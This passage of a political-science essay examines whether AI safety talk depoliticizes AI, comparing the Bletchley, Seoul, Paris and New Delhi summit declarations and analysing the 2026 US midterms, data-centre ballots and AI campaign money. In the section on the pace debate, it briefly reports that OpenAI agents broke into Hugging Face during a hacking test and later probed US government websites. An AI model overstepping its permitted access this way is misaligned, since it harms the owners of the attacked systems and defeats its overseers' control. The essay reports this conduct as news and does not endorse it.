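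Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), whose work Oleart and Flores Moleón draw on, compared national AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany in *Talking AI into Being*. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive and then called for national leadership to shape it, but they described very different futures. This suggests that a codebook could usefully separate claims about whether AI will transform society from claims about how, because a government can deny that anyone has a choice about the first and still leave a good deal of choice about the second.

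### What governments agreed at four summits

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) came from the leaders of only ten countries and the EU. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) also reproduces a longer statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. China joined the Bletchley declaration but neither of the Seoul statements.

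The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories to the Paris declaration, while the French presidency counted 61 countries, according to AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025). The New Delhi declaration had the most support. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency.

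| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Misuse and loss of control of the most capable models | Severe risks from those models, alongside the need for innovation and inclusion | Unequal access to AI, with concerns about energy and jobs | Too little affordable infrastructure, skill and research capacity |
| Who should act | Everyone, but especially frontier developers | Developers, governments and safety institutes | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Countries and industry, voluntarily |
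| Remedies | Shared science, safety testing, national policies based on risk | A network of institutes, outside evaluations, thresholds for severe risk | A public-interest AI platform, observatories for energy and jobs | Voluntary charters, shared tools and training guides |
| Distribution | Between countries; also bias and fairness | Benefits for all, including vulnerable groups | Between countries and, briefly, between companies | Between countries, and access for "all sections of society" |
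| Conflict of interest | Not stated | Not stated | Implied by a reference to market concentration | Not stated |

The Bletchley declaration mentions housing, employment and justice, and calls fairness, privacy and bias "critically important", but its joint agenda covers only frontier risks. It gives the other harms a paragraph and leaves them to existing international efforts.

At Seoul, the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", but these goals can also conflict. Six more months of testing may make a model safer but delay a small firm that wants to build a product with it, and the leaders didn't say which goal should take priority. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on "identifying thresholds" at which risks would be severe. Somebody has to choose how much danger counts as severe, but the word "identifying"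 makes it sound as if the thresholds already exist and experts need only find them. However, the ministers also recognized that setting up frameworks for managing these risks is a government's job, which gives voters somebody to hold responsible.

In Paris, governments came closest to naming an economic conflict. Their priorities included "avoiding market concentration", which implies that a few companies could become too powerful. They also wanted AI to improve working conditions and "social dialogue", the usual European term for talks between employers and unions. But the concrete actions they listed were a platform to support public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study jobs, and discussions and an observatory on energy. The platform might give people an alternative to the dominant companies, but no government promised to investigate those companies or break them up.

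The governments in New Delhi wrote that "the choices that we make today" will shape the world future generations inherit, which implies that the future is not inevitable. But they didn't say what the options were or who disagreed about them. They also left out human rights, which appear in all three earlier texts. People have a much stronger basis for complaint when an official or a company violates rights that a government recognizes than when they don't receive a promised share of "benefits."

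### Who refused to sign in Paris, and why almost everyone signed in New Delhi

The United States and Britain didn't sign the Paris statement. At first neither explained why, as Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) noted. AL24 News attributed the decisions to national interests and regulation. A British government spokesperson then said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

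The British government thought the statement left out something important about the dangers of AI, while the American government worried about what politicians might do to the industry. A researcher who coded only the signed text would find broad agreement on inclusive and sustainable AI and miss the open disagreement about it between allied governments. The refusals also gave journalists and opposition politicians a reason to ask both governments what they objected to.

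A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements on 21 February and described them as evidence of a "broad-based global consensus". The declaration's wording may explain why even countries at war with each other endorsed it. The signatories use the word "voluntary" ten times, and they "take note" of something, such as a training guide, six times. Diplomats use that phrase to acknowledge a document without committing themselves to it.

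The New Delhi summit declaration does not commit anyone to anything, so it leaves governments and parliaments free to make their own decisions about AI. The French parliament could regulate AI as strictly after the summit as before it. Critics of post-politics might see the declaration as managed consensus, but it would depoliticize AI only if governments later used it as a reason not to regulate, for example by telling their parliaments that the world had agreed on voluntary measures.

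### Less talk of safety has not meant more politics

Governments have come to talk about AI safety less. If talk of safety depoliticizes AI, one might expect this decline to bring the politics back. The table counts three words in the main text of each declaration, using the leaders' declaration for Seoul.

| Word | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
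| Adoption | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Voluntary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The counts need careful interpretation. The Seoul declaration is about half as long as Bletchley's, so its leaders mentioned safety more often relative to its length. Their single use of "adoption" refers to the United Nations adopting a resolution, not to people using AI. A program might make a worse mistake by counting "democratic" as a sign of politics in the "Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI", which the New Delhi signatories took note of. The charter is about making AI resources more widely available, not about letting people vote.

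The Paris statement fits the expectation, since governments wrote less about safety there and more about jobs, inequality and the power of companies. The New Delhi declaration is an exception, because its signatories never mentioned safety or risk but described no political conflict either. They wrote mainly about spreading AI so that everybody benefits. Four texts are too few to establish a trend, but this exception is enough to show that dropping the word "safety" doesn't by itself lead governments to write openly about political conflict.

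Talk of growth can obscure who is harmed by AI just as well as talk of safety can. In Paris, governments at least wanted to study AI's effects on jobs and encourage talks between employers and unions. In New Delhi, they took note of voluntary principles for reskilling workers. If an employer plans to replace a call center worker with a chatbot, this approach treats her problem as a lack of the right skills. Good training may help her, but this is a fairly clear case of what Li calls rendering technical, because the remedy does not address the employer's decision to replace her. The Seoul ministers had been even more optimistic, and expected AI in industry to "reduce the burden on employees".

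Some of this blandness is common to diplomacy on any subject. Dozens of governments have to accept every word, and the easiest way to settle an argument is often to delete the disputed sentence. But consensus doesn't always require bland text. In the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which more than 170 governments accepted in 1992, rich countries acknowledged a particular responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the global environment and the money and technology they control. The AI summits have produced no comparable sentence about the countries that host the leading AI companies. Researchers could test whether AI declarations are unusually apolitical by using the same codebook to code them and declarations on climate, trade and nuclear weapons.

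Researchers would then have to find out how people used the texts. A member of parliament could quote the Paris statement's words on market concentration to demand an inquiry into a company, or a minister could cite New Delhi's voluntary measures to refuse one. Parliamentary records are public in many of the countries that signed, so researchers could count how often each happens and check whether the minister's answer ends the argument.

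## Whether AI safety has left or entered political contest

If talk of AI safety depoliticizes AI, people should now be arguing less about how companies develop it, or finding it harder to hold anybody responsible. Elections, bills and public quarrels can show, at least roughly, whether that has happened, which summit declarations can't, though each measure of political contest has its own weakness.

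| Measure | Contest is rising if | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Public salience | More people say the issue affects their vote | People can hold strong opinions and vote on something else |
| Party positions | Voters can choose between candidates who would do different things | Candidates can differ in speeches and act alike in office |
| Bills and votes | Legislators have to take sides in public | A bill that someone blocks early leaves no vote to count |
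| Campaign spending | Rival groups pay to elect people who disagree | Money can also keep an issue off the agenda |
| Protest | People organise against particular decisions | A small protest may change a decision and a large one may not |
| Who gets a hearing | Outsiders can challenge the question as well as the answer | An invitation to speak isn't influence |

Most of the recent figures are American, because the United States held midterm elections on 3 November 2026.

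### What voters thought and what they voted on

In late September, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. People who like using AI can still want its developers to slow down, and opinion of AI itself was almost evenly split. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) found 46% favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable in early October, a more favourable result than the month before.

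Polls gave different answers about whether AI affected votes, depending on how pollsters asked. Brent Buchanan, who runs a Republican polling firm, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. In NBC's exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

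These results needn't conflict, because AI mattered to many voters but was the top issue for very few. Buchanan's question seems to have made AI compete with every other issue, while the exit polls let people rate several issues as important. A woman who votes mainly on the cost of living, and blames a data centre for her electricity bill, would count towards the exit poll figures but not towards Buchanan's 1%.

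The side opposing data centres won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests about them. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. But many of these voters may not have had AI safety in mind. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published in Talking Points Memo, describes an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among respondents who explained their opposition to data centres, the most common reasons were the environment (28%) and noise and other effects on daily life (15%). Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

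That counts against the idea that alarm about AI has depoliticized its infrastructure, but it is little evidence about how companies train and release models. Some people also seem to be both angry and resigned. A Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job told the pollsters' reporter that he could do nothing to control AI: "It's going to evolve." In Hay's terms, he has put the issue in the realm of necessity, even though it featured heavily in the campaign.

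### Parties, money and bills

Many Democrats ran against the technology industry and won. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressives in the House, said the new majority must protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", as quoted by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Republicans were divided. Trump defended data centres, while other Republicans changed their minds as the election approached.

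Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said his pause was "in name only", promised a moratorium and beat him. This is a clear case of politicization, because permits that the state had been issuing automatically became something the governor had to defend.

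Nationally, voters don't yet see much of a choice between the parties on AI. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither.

Two rival networks spent at least $117 million between them on the elections. Public First, which Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, help to fund, wants stricter regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

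| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many without much of a record on AI, so its higher success rate doesn't mean that voters preferred its policies. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts crypto and AI groups together and finds that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning.

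Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's frontier AI law, lost his congressional primary in June after opponents spent $8 million to defeat him. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a major state AI law, won seats in the House. Bores's opponents would not have spent that much if they regarded AI safety as a question settled by experts.

But campaign money can also prevent a public argument. NDTV Profit points out that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a federal law much more easily than its supporters can pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman likewise said that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. If a bill dies because a few friendly senators won't support it, there may never be a vote that anyone has to explain to the public. Lukes described this kind of power, which keeps conflict off the agenda. Campaign spending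 doesn't always work, though. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out for state AI rules that its funders oppose.

Protest is harder to count. A handful of people went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's offices in September 2025, and both companies continued their work. Employees have sometimes had more influence. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

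### The argument over pace, July to September 2026

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

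Politicians soon took up the break-in. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over it, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). In Australia, where the government now plans binding rules, a parliamentary hearing covered AI safety.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*, September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and said Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat,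 *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

Trump disagreed more loudly, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported that month. Later in September, OpenAI paused training again, this time of its most capable models, after admitting that its agents had probed US government websites. Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026).

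Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no law requires them to keep their word. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", said the companies had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

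The accord looks like a good example of depoliticization because it leaves to the companies a decision Congress could make, but Trump's role in it fits the theory badly. British ministers distanced themselves from decisions on interest rates, whereas Trump said that there would be no brakes and that he was the guardrail, so anyone who dislikes the result knows whom to blame. In the September poll, 67% already disapproved of his handling of AI.

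OpenAI's pauses are nearly the reverse. The company told the public that it had stopped, which gave people something to argue about, but it chose when to stop and what would count as safe enough to start again. Hawley could demand documents and embarrass its executives, but he couldn't order a pause or extend one. People argued publicly about these decisions much more in 2026 than in earlier years, but the public gained little more control over them.

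### Pace and control, or who owns and who earns

One can read all this as safety advocates bringing AI into politics by demanding public decisions about what companies build and how fast, as they did with the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The replies matter as much as the demands, because powerful people have openly rejected them and voters can compare the two sides. On this reading, the third condition fails because political contest has increased.

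On a less flattering reading, safety advocates have opened an argument about pace and control but left out ownership and distribution. Neither Amodei's three steps nor anything in the accord would change who owns the most capable models or who gets the money they earn. The two campaign networks differ a great deal on regulation, but UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes a key dispute between such groups as whether one federal system should override state laws. That dispute matters, but an AI company could keep its owners and profits under either arrangement.

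Both networks also get most of their money from the technology industry, and NDTV Profit calls them "unabashed promoters of AI". In a North Carolina primary in March, a Public First group spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee defeat Nida Allam, a challenger from the left. Foushee helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, so the group had a reason to support her unrelated to economics. Still, voters interested in public ownership of AI were unlikely to hear about it from either network.

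The election counts against the stronger version of this reading, that safety talk has kept such subjects out of the dispute altogether. Candidates talked about jobs, electricity prices and billionaires all year. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia combined complaints about billionaires and safety in his victory speech, when he described tech titans building bunkers while warning that their products might cause extinction. The public also worries about more than extinction. In the October poll that The Pulse of NH reports, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 54% saw a high risk of more inequality, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

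Distribution did enter the dispute, mostly through Democrats, unions and people living near data centres, but it lacks a policy programme. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who were frightened for their careers. Asked how policymakers should respond, he admitted, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet" (quoted in Mills). He mentioned training and possible rules on layoffs, but said the rules would be hard to enforce. By contrast, Nick Penniman, a campaigner on the same panel, readily named the remedies he wanted for dangerous products, which were liability rules and an agency to test systems before companies release them.

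It is unclear why the safety proposals are so much further along. Critics suspect that safety groups have taken up the time of the experts and congressional staff who write bills. A good law on layoffs may also be harder to draft than one on incident reports. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will offer a rough test. If members introduce bills on layoffs, taxes or public ownership and safety groups lobby against them, or persuade sponsors to drop those parts in favour of testing, the critics will have the evidence they need. If such bills fail because of ordinary business opposition, or because nobody can work out what to put in them, safety talk is a poor explanation.

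### Keeping out of party politics

Some safety advocates worry that all this attention will make AI a partisan issue, though they don't necessarily want less public debate. With climate change and Covid masks in the United States, people came to infer each other's party from their opinion, and many then stopped listening to evidence from the other side. The same division over AI could make safety laws harder to pass and keep. A bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate usually needs some from both parties, and if only one party cares about a safety law, the other may repeal it.

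An issue can avoid a party label and still be political. A campaign can demand a public decision and name its opponents while seeking support from both parties. Votes on data centres roughly fit this pattern. The law professor Nathaniel Persily told the panel that Democrats and Republicans voted similarly in the places that restricted data centres.

Some questions about AI divide the parties more than others, so a group that wants to stay neutral may be tempted to drop the divisive ones.

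| Share of Americans who say | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that people lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 55% | 13 | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| Opposed to a data centre in their community | 65% | 76% | 52% | 24 | Talking Points Memo |
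| High risk of more economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 36% | 30 | The Pulse of NH |

The parties disagree almost twice as much about inequality as about extinction, so an advocate who wants Republican votes has a reason to talk about losing control of AI rather than about who gets rich from it. This could narrow the debate even if no one believes that distribution is a technical matter or unimportant.

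But the choice of words seems to matter as much as the subject. Majorities in both parties see a high risk of job losses, and similar shares of both want the government to protect workers. Brendan Steinhauser, who once managed a Republican senator's campaign and now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says voters associate data centres with their fear of losing their livelihoods and with "corruption" from "Big Tech oligarchs". He is complaining about money and power even though he has good reason to keep conservatives on his side. Staying neutral between parties therefore doesn't require anyone to avoid talking about money and power, though it may tempt them to.

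Others want AI safety to be openly contested in politics. *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political*, an essay from the AI safety group AISIG, argues that deciding what counts as "safe" is a political choice, because it can mean trading efficiency against privacy, or growth against the environment. It relies on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that the people affected by a decision should have an equal opportunity to take part in making it, and that democracy needs both the right to oppose and broad participation. Since AI affects nearly everyone and a few companies control it, the essay concludes that ownership of AI is becoming "the main question of political power".

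The essay's remedies fall somewhat short of this. It recommends citizens' assemblies, bodies that mix experts with affected communities, more transparency, AI education and unions. Several of these might help, and a strong union could certainly win workers a larger share of the gains, but none of them transfers ownership. Citizens' assemblies are also an odd choice for an open struggle, since Pettit recommended randomly selected panels as a way to take decisions away from politicians.

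### Invited to speak

More people can take part in AI policymaking without any change in who decides. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey reflect on consultations in Britain and Canada that they took part in. They treat a consultation as a drama with stages and roles, in which researchers and other "experts" play an ambivalent part. Consultations give experts a chance to influence policy, but the messages that come to dominate around them include hype and the claim that AI is inevitable. An expert who attends to object may therefore help make the process look open.

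Their account rests on their own experience, so it is hard to say how common the problem is, but Canada offers one example. Critics complained that the government's consultations on AI rules favoured business, and a parliamentary committee held hearings on the bill in 2023. The bill died without becoming law when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

The international summits have opened up too. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compares the four held so far. It was published by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups and academics. Campaigners and researchers had little part in Bletchley. In Paris they sat on working groups, with mixed results, and had restricted access to the main summit. In New Delhi the government set up expert groups, put civil society sessions on the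 official programme and let the general public in. But civil society had to stay outside on the day the Indian prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox": groups receive more and more invitations to speak but have hardly any role in setting the agenda or making decisions. They attribute this partly to how the summits are organised. The summits have no secretariat and no settled way to choose the next host, so groups can't prepare years ahead. The summits also have no procedure for incorporating what people say into the final text, and nobody checks afterwards whether governments kept their promises.

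The authors have a stake in this, since they organised a meeting of more than 400 people at the Delhi summit and want groups like theirs to have a larger role. A government could reply that it answers to voters and a campaign group doesn't. That reply is fair when the government has put its position to its own parliament, but much less so when it is improvising with chief executives in a hotel. Contest at the summits hasn't fallen since Bletchley, where most of the people at the Delhi meeting weren't present. The danger is in what governments can claim afterwards, as it was with the forty meetings about a runway.

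### Needed under any government

Safety researchers can reply to much of this criticism that whoever ends up in charge of AI will need it to follow instructions. For example, an elected board that writes the rules for a nationalised AI company's model might forbid it to help landlords turn away tenants with foreign names. That rule would achieve very little if landlords could evade it by wording their requests cleverly. Public ownership would presumably not have improved the behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face either.

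This seems right, and it means technical safety is more than a distraction from politics, because a democracy can't govern a machine that nobody can control. But "any political settlement" is too broad. If voters banned superintelligence, they would need inspectors and ways to detect secret training runs much more than a method for aligning it. Progress on alignment might even weaken the ban, because companies could then argue that the product was safe enough to sell.

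Some technical safety work is more useful to one group than to another. A better way to make a model follow its developer's instructions helps the developer first, while a way for outsiders to find out what a developer has trained a model to do helps regulators, journalists and customers. A funder who can afford only one of them is also deciding which group to give more power.

The reply also leaves open who should decide while the research is going on. If people put off the political questions until the technical ones are solved, the companies will have spent those years signing up customers, building data centres and gaining allies in Congress. By the time a legislature takes up the question of ownership, hospitals, banks and government ministries may depend on the companies it wants to control.
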